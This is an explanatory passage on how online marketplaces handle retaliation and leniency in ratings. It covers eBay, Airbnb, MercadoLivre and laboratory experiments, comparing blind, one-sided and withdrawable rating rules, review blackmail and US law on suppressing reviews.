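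| Seller, after praise from the buyer | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Seller, after a negative from the buyer | no clear change | no clear change | 5.3 |

The figure of 2.5 for very dissatisfied buyers is the best evidence in these data that buyers fear retaliation. Once a seller has praised a buyer, he has used his one rating and can't retaliate, and buyers with a serious complaint become more likely to make it. Praise alone should make them more lenient, as it does with buyers who are only mildly disappointed.

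Mildly dissatisfied buyers are even less likely to leave feedback after the seller has praised them, which doesn't seem to be due to fear of retaliation. They may feel that they owe the seller something, or think the problem is too small to mention. Bolton and colleagues suggest in *Engineering cooperation* that people are lenient when they can't tell who was at fault. Personal contact may have a similar effect. In *You Get What You Give*, Proserpio, Xu and Zervas (2018) cite research on the accommodation site Airbnb which found that people report fewer bad experiences after meeting the other party in person.

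Many eBay buyers with complaints still left no negative rating after the site barred sellers from rating buyers negatively. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a blog post about a later study, gives figures for 44 million American trades in October 2011. Buyers opened a formal dispute in 1% of these trades but left a negative rating in only 0.39%, so at least six in ten disputes led to no negative rating. The study's explanation is that a seller could still harass or sue a buyer who complained.

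Earlier complaints about a seller seem to make buyers more willing to complain. Dellarocas and Wood found that dissatisfied buyers were much more likely to leave a negative rating if the seller already had some. This supports one explanation for why eBay sellers got their second negative rating more quickly than their first, which is that buyers' behavior had changed rather than the sellers'.

### Praise in return for praise

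Many eBay sellers wrote to buyers after a smooth trade to say that they had left a positive rating and would like one in return. Others promised to rate buyers once the buyers had rated them. The table shows that this worked, since satisfied buyers responded about three times as fast after receiving a positive rating.

Exchanged praise is useful when both sides mean it, because the hope of getting a rating back encourages people to record good trades. It also makes a missing rating more informative, because fewer satisfied buyers leave no rating. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that more than 60% of the coin buyers who left no rating were dissatisfied. They recommend that sites publish how many of a seller's trades went unrated, which eBay didn't show.

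A positive rating can also discourage the person who receives it from complaining. Even very dissatisfied sellers reported their complaints only a quarter as fast after the buyer had rated them positively, so a buyer who paid late could protect her record by praising the seller first. As a result, members' records across eBay varied little. Of about 743,000 members with at least one rating, 67% had only positive ones.

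### Rating inflation

Ratings can become too generous even when traders can't exchange good ratings for good ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers and workers rate each other without first seeing the other's rating. The share of jobs for which the worker received a perfect five stars rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016.

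Between 2006 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars. Better work could explain some of the increase, so the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment. The later comments would have earned only 4.25 stars by the early standard. By this measure, about two thirds of the increase was inflation, and the true inflation was larger if the comments also became kinder. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

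The site also asked employers in private whether they would hire the worker again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% had publicly given more than four stars. In March 2015, the site began publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new ones so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores started rising at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm a worker's prospects, since an employer who feared only revenge would have had little reason to raise scores that workers couldn't trace.

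They suggest that inflation feeds on itself. When nearly everyone gets five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers become reluctant to give even that. Their formal model has only good and bad ratings and doesn't include this effect. In the model, a bad rating hurts a worker less as more employers give undeserved praise, because a good rating is then worth less. If half the workers produce good work 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the worker's loss from a bad rating falls from 0.36 of the value of a good job when all employers are honest to 0.18 when none are. The model explains why employers start to inflate ratings and why the rise levels off, but a self-reinforcing rise would need a scale with more than two ratings.

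### Revenge or silence

eBay let each trader leave only one rating per trade, so an exchange of revenge ratings could not go beyond one from each side, and even that was rare. Both sides left a negative rating in 43 of the 51,062 coin auctions, and both left a problematic one in about 0.7% of the trades that Bolton and colleagues studied.

Silence was far more common than negative ratings on both sides. If 21% of coin buyers were dissatisfied, there were about 10,800 of them, and they left only 354 negative or neutral ratings. Much of the silence was probably due to leniency or indifference, but if just 1% of it was due to fear, about 100 buyers kept quiet out of fear, more than twice the number of auctions that ended with negatives on both sides. Buyers with serious complaints were less likely to stay silent. About 360 buyers were very dissatisfied and 191 left a negative rating, so perhaps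 170 said nothing. The model's estimates of how often such buyers report imply a lower number.

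## Which rules on who rates, and when ratings appear, reduce retaliation?

The seller of the scratched lens could take revenge because he read the buyer's complaint while he could still rate her, and because his rating did her some harm. With blind ratings, the site hides each rating until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed, so he has to rate her before he knows what she wrote. With one-sided ratings, only the buyer rates, so he can read her complaint but can't rate her in return.

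Bolton and colleagues compared these two fixes when they advised eBay on changing its rules. Either could encourage more honest complaints but also do some damage.

### Drawbacks of each repair

Blind ratings make it harder to exchange praise for praise, so fewer people may bother to record a good trade.

They also let a seller delay a bad rating. If he expects a complaint, he can leave the buyer unrated, which keeps her rating hidden until the deadline. A seller with one sale a day could make 90 more sales before the complaint appeared under a 90-day deadline, which eBay had, but only 14 under a two-week deadline.

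In the earlier deterrence model, with p = 0.6 and permanent marks, cheating costs a seller 49.5 on average. If every mark appears five trades late, the cost falls to 29.2, which is too little to deter a seller who would gain 30 by cheating. But blind ratings may make cheated buyers more willing to complain. If that raises p to 0.8, marks can appear seven trades late and still deter him.

Even when ratings are hidden, a seller can guess that he'll get a bad one. If he knows he sent a scratched lens, he can rate the buyer badly because he expects her to do the same. A dealer who trades with the same partner every week can also wait until the ratings appear and retaliate in the next trade, so blind ratings protect strangers better than regular partners.

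One-sided ratings remove this form of revenge, but sellers can no longer warn each other about buyers who don't pay or who make false complaints. Newcomers also lose a way to build a record. On eBay, many traders earned their first good ratings as buyers before they began to sell.

eBay could also keep its two-sided ratings and add a separate rating that only buyers give and that sellers can't trace. This would preserve the exchange of praise, but a frightened buyer might praise the seller in public and complain only in the protected rating. Someone who read only the public ratings would then be misled.

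### RentACoder and MercadoLivre

RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, switched from open to blind ratings in spring 2005. The site explained on its help page that it did so because of the threat of retaliation. Bolton and colleagues analysed 192,392 transactions and found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 in the 15 months before the switch to 0.21 in the 21 months after.

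Since the rest of the site stayed the same, this is good evidence that people had been adjusting their ratings to what they had read. It is weaker evidence that fear had suppressed complaints, because the average ratings of programmers and customers didn't change significantly. Programmers also received fewer ratings, and customers received slightly more.

MercadoLivre, a Brazilian auction site that eBay bought in 2001, hid all ratings for 21 days after a trade and accepted no new ones after that. The table compares it with two eBay sites that had open ratings. "Problematic" again means negative, neutral or later withdrawn.

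| | MercadoLivre | eBay US | eBay Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that buyers rated | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| Trades that sellers rated | 88% | 77% | 77% |
| Problematic ratings from buyers | 18.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Problematic ratings from sellers | 29.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Agreement between the two ratings (Kendall's tau) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Buyers in Brazil complained about ten times as often as buyers elsewhere, and they rated almost as many trades. The 18.7% is also close to Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that 21% of eBay's coin buyers were dissatisfied. So the blind rule may have led buyers to report dissatisfaction that buyers on the other sites kept to themselves.

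But Bolton and colleagues warn that Brazil may have had different trading customs, or less reliable payment and postal services. The sellers' ratings support this caution. Brazilian sellers complained more than 20 times as often as American ones, and removing the fear of retaliation can't easily explain that, because the fear mainly restrained buyers on eBay. More trades probably went wrong in Brazil, which would also explain why buyers' and sellers' ratings agreed so closely although neither side could see the other's rating before leaving its own.

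### Sites where only the buyer's rating counts

On Amazon's German site, sellers could rate buyers, but other sellers couldn't see those ratings, so few sellers did. Bolton and colleagues surveyed 91 sellers there and estimated that buyers rated about 41% of transactions, little more than half the rate on eBay. In a sample of 320,609 ratings, 81.5% were the full five stars, and only about 4% were three or fewer.

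A similar contrast existed within eBay's Chinese site, where ratings from buyers who hadn't proved their identity didn't count towards a seller's score. These buyers rated 3% of their trades, compared with 15% for verified buyers. Both cases suggest that people rate less when they can't expect a rating in return, though the unverified buyers may simply have been less committed to the site.

Fewer ratings overall need not weaken deterrence. In the deterrence model, the effect depends on how often cheated buyers complain, and a site can lose many ratings from satisfied buyers without losing any complaints. However, fewer ratings make it harder to tell a seller with few problems from one whose customers rarely leave ratings.

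### A laboratory market with three rating systems

Bolton and colleagues then built a market in which only the rating rules varied. They recruited 192 students in Cologne in April 2007 and assigned 64 to each of three rating systems. In each of 60 rounds, three potential buyers bid for one seller's item. The winner paid, and the seller then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the winner values a perfect item at 200 and pays 150. Full quality costs the seller 100, so each of them gains 50. At half quality, the seller gains 100 and the winner loses 50. If the seller delivers nothing, he gains 150 and the winner loses 150.

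With open ratings, a trader who hadn't yet rated could see the partner's rating and respond. With blind ratings, neither trader could see the other's rating before deciding. In the third system, buyers could also say on a five-point scale how satisfactory the quality was, and sellers saw only the average of these answers. Each rating cost its author 1 unit.

| | Open | Blind | Open plus buyer-only rating |
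|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Agreement between the two ratings (Kendall's tau) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score at which a buyer gained by trusting | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain in efficiency over open ratings | | 16% | 27% |

Efficiency here is the share of the largest possible gains from trade that the market achieved. It was 47% with open ratings. Only the 27% gain was statistically significant, but with only eight independent groups per system, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real gain of 16%. It therefore doesn't establish that the added rating works better than blind ratings.

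Buyers in all three systems praised perfect quality and criticised very poor quality. But when quality was between 40% and 99%, where a seller could plausibly expect a positive rating, buyers gave lower ratings under either repair than under the open system. Later buyers could therefore learn more from a good score. Sellers also needed less time to earn a useful score, which should help newcomers.

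With better information, sellers gained more from delivering quality. Each additional percentage point of quality cost a seller 1 unit and raised his average future profit by an estimated 0.18 units or so under either repair. If he gained that much on each later sale, he would recover the cost after six sales. With open ratings, the estimated gain was only 0.08 units and not statistically different from zero.

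Sellers' participation in rating fell from about 60% to 34% with blind ratings, but the market lost little information. Buyers in this experiment paid automatically and could not cheat, so a seller's rating revealed nothing about the buyer's conduct. A revenge rating could even mislead later buyers because, as on eBay, it also lowered the rated buyer's score as a seller.

The drop in how often buyers rated, from 80% to 68%, was less serious than it could have been because the missing ratings came mainly from better trades. Buyers who received poor goods were more likely to rate under either repair than under the open system.

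Buyers' and sellers' blind ratings still matched to some extent, although only sellers could have done anything wrong. Some sellers who delivered poor quality probably expected a bad rating and gave the buyer one first. The blind rule limited retaliation in this market but didn't eliminate it.

In the experiment, sellers couldn't delay a rating by withholding their own, which may make blind ratings look better than they would be on a real site. There were also no dishonest buyers, which may do the same for buyer-only ratings.

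### eBay's detailed seller ratings

eBay chose the added rating. It began testing it in several countries in March 2007 and introduced it worldwide in May. Besides the usual public rating, buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. The site published only averages, only after a seller had received ten ratings, and only from the past 12 months.

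The averages hid individual buyers well if the seller had many sales. Suppose a seller has 200 ratings averaging 4.8, and the site rounds to one decimal place. A new one-star rating leaves the displayed average at 4.8. If he has only ten ratings with the same average, the displayed average drops to 4.5, so he knows that the new rating was a one or a two and may be able to guess who gave it.

Early data from eBay suggest that sellers rarely identified and punished buyers who criticized them only in the detailed ratings. Among buyers who gave the lowest possible detailed rating, Bolton and colleagues found that those who also left a negative public rating received a negative rating from the seller 46.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those who left a positive public rating.

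This comparison also helps separate revenge from honest dissatisfaction. Both groups of buyers gave equally bad detailed ratings, but sellers almost never complained about buyers whose criticism they couldn't see. Some buyers who left public praise may have been more polite or received a refund, but a difference this large is hard to explain without revenge.

About 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star praised the seller in public, as did 30% of those whose ratings averaged two. Public and protected ratings were therefore sometimes inconsistent, as feared, but fewer than 2% of detailed averages were that low, so the problem affected at most about six ratings in a thousand.

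The public ratings hardly changed. Most sellers kept a perfect public record, but very few had a perfect average in the detailed ratings. Buyers seem to have used the detailed ratings, since sellers with good ones sold more of their listed items than before and sellers with poor ones sold fewer. eBay kept the figures behind this result confidential, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was.

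### Airbnb's randomised test

Airbnb tested blind ratings on its live site in 2014. Until that July, guests and hosts had 30 days to review each other, and each review appeared immediately (*More Reviews May Not Help*, 2021). Airbnb then cut the period to 14 days and hid reviews until both sides had written one or the time had run out.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed the test Airbnb ran before the change. Airbnb assigned the two systems at random, and the main sample covers stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014. Because both systems ran on the same site at the same time, the test avoids the main weakness of the comparison with Brazil.

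*Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, an early draft by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), reports that guests reviewed 67% of the 59,981 trips with open reviews and hosts reviewed 72%. The blind system raised the hosts' rate by 7 percentage points and also raised the guests' rate.

This increase contrasts with the fall in participation in the Cologne laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues attribute it to curiosity and to a wish to make the new review public. A host who hears that a guest has reviewed him can read the review at once by writing his own. The blind system made hosts 74% more likely to review within a day of the guest's review, and guests 39% more likely to do so after a host's review. Students in the laboratory had no such incentive, because they would see the other's rating at the end of the stage whether or not they gave their own.

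So the effect of blind ratings on participation may depend on whether writing a review unlocks the other party's review. With MercadoLivre's fixed 21-day wait, it did not. Early unlocking also helps later customers, because it makes reviews public sooner. The time between the first and second reviews fell by 35%, according to Mantica's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, a Boston University article about the study.

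Reviews became slightly more critical. The share of guests giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of guest reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Mantica reports that guests' and hosts' reviews also became less similar, and that the lower ratings came from people who would have reviewed under either system. The blind system therefore seems to have changed what people wrote, rather than just attracting more critical reviewers.

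Fradkin and colleagues conclude that hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of praise, but they found no sign that guests became better at avoiding poor hosts. Guests' later bookings also barely changed, with estimated differences in trips and nights of 1% or less, none clearly different from zero.

### Why honest ratings didn't change the market

The shift in ratings was probably too small for guests to notice. Mantica puts it at 0.25% on average, or about a hundredth of a star. Airbnb displayed an average only after three reviews, and it rounded that average to the nearest half star, according to Fradkin and Holtz (2022) in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* A host's average would therefore almost always look the same under either system.

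Airbnb also had less hidden dissatisfaction to uncover than eBay. It asked guests privately whether they would recommend the host, and more than 97% of those who reviewed said yes. Fradkin and colleagues report in the 2015 draft that only 6% of the others had still given five stars in public. That is fewer than two reviews in a thousand.

The private answers leave out guests who never reviewed. In the same draft, the researchers estimated that review texts missed 56% of bad experiences, mostly because people with bad experiences were less likely to review at all. Blind reviewing led some of these people to leave reviews, but far from all of them.

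Much of the remaining leniency came from personal contact, which blind reviews don't change. Some hosts sometimes rented out their whole home and sometimes a single room. Guests who took the room, and so probably met the host, were more likely to give four or five stars to a place they privately wouldn't recommend. In an Airbnb survey, some guests said they hadn't left a review because the host had been welcoming and they didn't want to hurt his reputation.

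In the laboratory market, by contrast, buyers often received poor goods, never met the seller, and saw exact scores. Its gain of 16% or 27% is therefore a poor forecast for a site where most stays go well. Blind ratings should help most where bad trades are common, fear of retaliation keeps many people from reporting them, and customers can see small differences between scores.

More reviews and harsher reviews don't always help buyers, either. In another Airbnb experiment, the site offered guests a $25 coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The offer produced more reviews, and they were more negative. But in his blog post about the results, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin reports that these listings didn't get more bookings and that guests were somewhat less well matched to them. The extra reviews were less informative about quality than voluntary ones.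 He therefore recommends that platforms track bookings and complaints for a year or more after changing their rules, instead of counting reviews and stars.

### eBay's ban on negative ratings of buyers

In May 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Sellers could still exchange praise with buyers or leave no rating, but they could no longer threaten to answer a bad rating with one of their own.

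In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied how the ban affected sellers. Buyers were more satisfied with sellers afterwards, but sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate. They concluded that existing sellers had improved their behaviour, since driving out bad sellers would have raised that rate.

They measured satisfaction with the detailed seller ratings, which buyers could already give without fear of revenge. If buyers had merely become more honest, these ratings should have stayed the same or fallen, so a rise suggests that the trades themselves got better. eBay introduced other features in 2008 too, so the ban may not be the only cause. The ban also left sellers free to retaliate outside the rating system, for instance by harassing a buyer who complained.

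The main objection to the ban was that it left buyers unaccountable. Suppose a buyer threatens to give an honest seller a bad rating unless he refunds the 35 she paid. If a permanent mark would cost him 90, as in the deterrence model, he loses less by refunding her. Before the ban, he could have warned other sellers about her, or threatened to. Now her record stays spotless, and she can try the same thing on the next seller.

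How serious buyer misconduct is depends on what buyers can do. On eBay, where buyers normally paid before the goods were shipped, evidence of it was only anecdotal. A site can also deal with some misconduct without ratings, for instance by recording missed payments itself.

Hosts who let strangers into their homes have more to fear, and they seem to use guests' records. Fradkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which hosts were less likely to turn away guests who had reviews than otherwise similar guests who had none. Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that both sides of a transaction can rate each other on Airbnb, Uber and the freelance site Upwork.

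A study by Rifkin, Kirk and Corus, in the same newsletter as Fradkin's post, found that negative reviews of customers can also slow a platform's growth. The harm was smaller if the reviews were private or customers could respond. A site could therefore show ratings of buyers only to sellers who are considering a deal with them. This would limit public embarrassment, but buyers who want to trade again would still have reason to fear a bad rating, so the site would have to make these ratings blind too.

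### Matching the rule to the market

The choice depends mainly on how much harm each side can do and whether the same people trade again.

| Rule | Market it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open two-sided ratings | Serious disputes are rare, and the site mainly needs more records of good trades | Revenge ratings and silence |
| Blind two-sided ratings, with early unlocking and a short deadline | Strangers who can both do real harm, as in home rentals or freelance work | Late warnings, and bad ratings given in anticipation |
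| One-sided ratings by buyers | Shops and auctions where buyers pay first and the site can check payment | Fewer ratings, and false complaints by buyers |
| Open two-sided ratings plus an anonymous buyer-only rating | Established sites where many people both buy and sell, and sellers have enough sales to hide each buyer in an average | Misleading public praise, and little anonymity with small sellers |
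| Buyers rate publicly, sellers may only praise | Sites that want to keep exchanged praise and where buyers can do little harm | Sellers can't warn each other about dishonest buyers |
| Blind ratings, with those of buyers shown only to sellers | Services where sellers need warnings but public criticism would drive customers away | Buyers may not know about false ratings or be able to contest them |

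## Should a bad rating be removable?

Suppose the seller of the scratched lens later apologises to the buyer and returns her 35, and she is satisfied. Other people can still read in her bad rating that he sends damaged goods and ignores complaints. Some sites let traders remove such a rating, which is called feedback withdrawal. Other sites keep it, whatever the seller does afterwards.

### The case for rewarding a repair

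A seller who already has a bad rating gains little by putting things right if the rating is permanent. In the deterrence model, a permanent mark costs him 90 in lost business, so he would gladly refund the buyer's 35 to have it removed. Economists call this late repair "making good", and sites that allow withdrawal hope to encourage it. Withdrawal also helps an honest seller with an undeserved rating, for example if the buyer later finds out that the carrier scratched the glass.

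But removal also makes cheating cheaper. Suppose a seller gains 30 by sending poor goods, and can erase a bad rating by spending that 30 to send proper ones. With p = 0.6, he replaces the goods for the 60% of buyers who complain and keeps the 30 from the 40% who don't. He gains 12 per trade on average, whereas a permanent mark would make cheating unprofitable. As with starting over under a new name, getting caught must cost him about 55 to deter him, including the cost of the replacement and any business he still loses.

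eBay gave a similar reason when it ended its withdrawal procedure in 2008. It wanted sellers to satisfy buyers from the start, not after a complaint. It also wanted to spare buyers unwelcome contact from sellers who hoped to change their minds.

### Why mutual withdrawal invites bad ratings

Between 2004 and 2008, eBay's procedure for withdrawing a rating required both traders to agree. In 2007, Frank Fortunato, who wrote advice for online sellers, recommended that a seller with a negative rating call the buyer, but only after giving her a negative too. This would give him leverage, and he might not be able to rate her later, because eBay accepted no new rating once the withdrawal process had begun.

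Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, quote this advice and work out its consequences. The final version, *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?*, appeared in 2018. In their model, the buyer decides whether to pay while the seller chooses the quality of the goods. Both then rate each other at the same time, and both get a chance to make amends. If either rating is negative, they vote on withdrawal, and if both vote yes, any negative rating becomes positive. The model assumes that a trader loses more from a negative rating than he could gain by cheating once, and that traders rate honestly when they have nothing to gain by lying.

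The argument runs backwards from the vote.

1. **The vote.** A trader with a negative rating votes for withdrawal, because that clears his own record whatever his partner did. A trader with a positive rating has nothing to clear, so she agrees only if her partner dealt honestly or has made good.
2. **Making good.** A trader with a negative rating therefore makes good only if his partner's rating is positive. If both have negatives, both will vote for withdrawal anyway, and he would be wasting his money.
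3. **The ratings.** A cheat who expects a negative gives one himself, so that he won't have to make good. His partner gives him one because he deserves it.
4. **Payment and delivery.** Every cheat ends up with a positive rating, so cheating does no harm to his reputation. The buyer keeps her money and the seller sends nothing.

Without the vote, neither trader gains by giving a false rating, and both deal honestly to avoid a negative rating. The argument doesn't depend on anger. Blind ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the traders in the model already rate without seeing each other's rating.

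### Mutual withdrawal in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues tested this with 248 participants in Cologne. They set up four markets, two with ratings from both sides and two with ratings from buyers only, and let ratings be withdrawn in one market of each pair. The buyer and seller each started every round with 100. The buyer could pay 100 for the goods, and each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 and was worth 3 to the buyer. Participants played 60 rounds with changing partners, and the researchers analysed rounds 11 to 50.

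In the two-sided markets, the withdrawal option reduced the share of buyers who paid immediately from 80% to 57%, and average quality from 43% to 33%. Some traders made amends later, which narrowed both gaps. The remaining difference in quality was not statistically significant.

Traders also began to use ratings to bargain. Buyers who had paid received a positive rating 93% of the time when ratings could not be removed and 76% of the time when they could. Both sides gave a negative rating in 14% of trades without the option of removal and in 47% with it.

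After the votes, both traders had a positive rating in 64% of trades without the option and 67% with it, so an operator who looked only at the share of good ratings would have missed the damage. Half of the buyers who never paid now had a positive rating, compared with 5% before.

Retaliation discouraged sellers from making amends, as the model predicts. Sellers who received a negative rating made amends 68% of the time if they had rated the buyer positively, and 34% of the time if they had rated the buyer negatively.

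However, retaliation didn't make withdrawal more likely. The traders agreed to withdraw in 61% of cases when only the buyer had given a negative, and in 57% when both had. As the model predicts, buyers who hadn't paid agreed to withdraw when they had received a negative that they wanted cleared. Those who had paid mostly ignored the pressure and agreed only if the seller made good, although refusing left them with a bad rating too. Bolton and colleagues see this as altruistic punishment by buyers who felt the seller had treated them unfairly.

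### Requests for withdrawal on eBay

The same study includes data on 573,567 eBay trades from June 2007, when the mutual rule was still in force. The table covers trades in which the buyer rated first and gave a negative. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | Seller gave a negative in return | Seller left no rating |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | 2,821 | 3,006 |
| Seller asked for withdrawal | 39% | 16% |
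| Requests that succeeded | 54% | 76% |
| Successful requests, as a share of all trades | 21% | 12% |

Sellers who had retaliated asked for withdrawal more than twice as often as those who hadn't, which fits Fortunato's advice. Each of their requests was less likely to succeed, but they asked so much more often that they got a larger share of their negative ratings withdrawn.

The success rate could be lower because angry buyers refused to give in, as in the laboratory. But Bolton and colleagues also consider that sellers who retaliate may be worse at settling disputes. The eBay records don't show who apologised, paid a refund or made threats. They also include ratings that eBay deleted for other reasons, such as a buyer's failure to pay, so some apparent successes may not have involved an agreement.

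About 16% of buyers' negative ratings disappeared within roughly four months, and withdrawal requests were still open for almost another 10%. This raised the share of positive ratings from buyers only from 96.8% to 97.2%, but negative ratings were the scarcest information on the site.

Buyers who refuse to remove truthful bad ratings help other traders by keeping those warnings on the record. Refusing damages their own reputations, so a site can't count on them to do it. Bolton and colleagues also note that people willing to punish others even when it hurts them may leave a market after receiving a bad rating given purely for strategic reasons.

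### Letting the author decide alone

Under a unilateral rule, each trader decides whether to remove the rating they gave. A seller can still give the buyer a bad rating in revenge, but can no longer offer to cancel both ratings at once. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues tested this change in the same kind of two-sided market in *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* (2023). They ran new sessions in 2017 and combined them with the earlier data. Earnings in the table are averages per trade.

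| | No withdrawal | Mutual | Unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid straight away | 77% | 57% | 88% |
| Buyers who had paid by the end | 80% | 68% | 92% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% | 40% |
| Non-paying buyers who ended with a positive rating | 11% | 50% | 7% |
| Sellers who delivered nothing but ended with a positive rating | 8% | 49% | 5% |
| Sellers' earnings | 131 | 127 | 140 |

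The unilateral rule undid the damage from mutual withdrawal, and buyers paid more often than in the market without withdrawal. Simple theory, under which traders should rate honestly in both markets, doesn't predict that second result. Bolton and colleagues attribute it to disagreement over what quality is good enough. One buyer may be content with half quality, which leaves both traders with 150, while another expects more. If the seller can respond to a complaint and the buyer can then change her rating, they have a chance to resolve the disagreement.

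The earnings data support this explanation. Buyers' earnings varied less from trade to trade under the unilateral rule, with a standard deviation of 40, compared with 56 in the market without withdrawal. But the quality of the goods was not significantly better, so the gain came mainly from more reliable payment.

The unilateral rule worked less well for traders who had done nothing wrong. *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, in the version by Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021), looks at sellers who had given a negative rating to a buyer who paid straight away. When the seller had also received one, he agreed to clear the buyer's record 96% of the time under the mutual rule but only 49% of the time under the unilateral rule. The unilateral rule relies on the seller's goodwill because it lacks the mutual rule's selfish incentive to correct an unfair rating.

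To keep the two procedures comparable, the experiment also required both traders to vote to open the ratings for revision before either could change one. The researchers say a site could drop this vote without changing the theoretical argument.

Letting buyers withdraw a bad rating does less harm in markets where only buyers rate, because the seller has no rating of the buyer to trade. In the first experiment, allowing withdrawal in this kind of market lowered initial quality from 47% to 42%, not a statistically significant change, and final ratings still reflected what sellers had delivered. Sellers with a negative rating fixed the problem 72% of the time when the buyer could remove the rating, and 4% when she couldn't.

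Bolton, Breuer and colleagues found that all the platforms they checked had given up mutual withdrawal. eBay, Etsy and the music marketplace Discogs now have one-sided ratings, while the Swiss auction site Ricardo and the ride service Uber let each side revise the rating it gave.

### Buyers who demand payment

A buyer who can remove her rating on her own can use it to bargain. In the one-sided laboratory market, buyers gave a negative rating in 29% of trades when ratings were final, but in 69% when they could change them later. Some probably did so to push the seller to add more quality, since they could change the rating to a positive one at no cost.

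In review blackmail, a buyer posts a bad review regardless of the product's quality, then demands money to remove it. *Decentralizing Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms*, by Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang, describes a Chinese court case in which a customer extorted five times the price of a laptop from its seller. The paper also cites research finding that about 26,000 sellers in one product category faced at least one attempt during a six-month period in 2012.

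In their model, the seller pays the ransom if it is smaller than the business a bad rating would lose him, as in the earlier example of a buyer who demands a refund. The blackmailer has to buy the product first, so he profits only if the ransom exceeds the price. A seller can protect himself by charging more, but honest customers then pay more too, and fewer of them buy and write reviews.

*Improving Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms* (Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang, 2023) compares two kinds of remedy for a disputed review. Usually, the seller reports the review and the platform rules on it. The Chinese marketplace Taobao tried letting the seller remove the review himself. If the platform later judged the review genuine, it put the review back and the seller paid a penalty.

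What a blackmailer can demand depends on the platform's speed and accuracy. Let s be the chance that it rules before the review does harm, a the chance that it recognises a malicious review, H the harm from a bad review, and c the seller's cost of filing a report. The largest ransom he will pay is

- (1 − s × a) × H + c if the platform rules on his report, and
- (1 − a) × (s × H + penalty) if he removes the review himself.

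The penalty must be at least (1 − s) × H. Otherwise, he would also remove genuine complaints and benefit until the platform caught him. The next table uses H = 90, c = 5 and the smallest penalty that prevents this. For simplicity, it keeps H fixed.

| Largest ransom | Slow, accurate (s = 0.5, a = 0.9) | Quick, careless (s = 0.9, a = 0.5) | Quick, accurate (s = 0.9, a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90 | 90 | 90 |
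| Platform rules on a report | 54.5 | 54.5 | 22.1 |
| Seller removes the review | 9 | 45 | 9 |

A buyer who uses a bad review to blackmail the seller of a lens priced at 35 profits whenever the ransom is above 35. Platform rulings on disputed reviews prevent this only if they are both quick and accurate. Letting sellers remove reviews themselves works even if rulings are slow, because the review is gone while the platform investigates, but the rulings must still be accurate.

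The penalty can also be too high. In the first column, the penalty must be at least 45 to protect genuine complaints. Above 305, the seller is so afraid of a mistaken ruling that he would pay a ransom of more than 35, and blackmail becomes profitable again.

A mediocre ruling system can be worse for the seller than no system. When buyers believe that sellers report malicious reviews and the platform removes them, they take the remaining bad reviews more seriously, which raises H and therefore the ransom.

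These results depend on assumptions that favour seller-led removal. In the model, the platform eventually examines every review that a seller removes and never mistakes a genuine complaint for blackmail. In practice, a seller might fake evidence of a threat, or remove a genuine complaint expecting that nobody will check. The model also uses the seller's profit to compare the remedies. A site that wants to deter cheating would also have to measure how many truthful complaints disappear.

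### Sellers who threaten their critics

A seller may pressure a critic without using the rating system. He might include a $500 charge for bad reviews in his terms of sale, or send the buyer a letter threatening to sue. Such a threat can be worse for the buyer than a revenge rating.

The United States has two main federal rules against suppressing customer reviews. One, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, voids clauses in standard, non-negotiable contracts that forbid customers to review a business, charge them for doing so, or make them hand over the rights to their reviews. A business can still sue for defamation over a false statement.

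The second rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has a section on suppressing reviews, which bans groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation and false public accusations, according to the marketing firm Momentic. The ban on false accusations might cover some revenge comments, such as a seller's public claim that a buyer never paid when he knows that she did.

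The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, and courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, according to the FTC's guidance. In a form letter prepared in December 2025, the *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the FTC asks the recipient to name the person responsible for its review policies within five business days and to describe how it will comply.

The FTC rule also bans buying positive or negative reviews, which may limit how a seller can make amends to a buyer. A seller who refunds the buyer and leaves the rating up to her is only settling a complaint, but he comes close to buying a review if he pays her on condition that she replace her negative review with a positive one.

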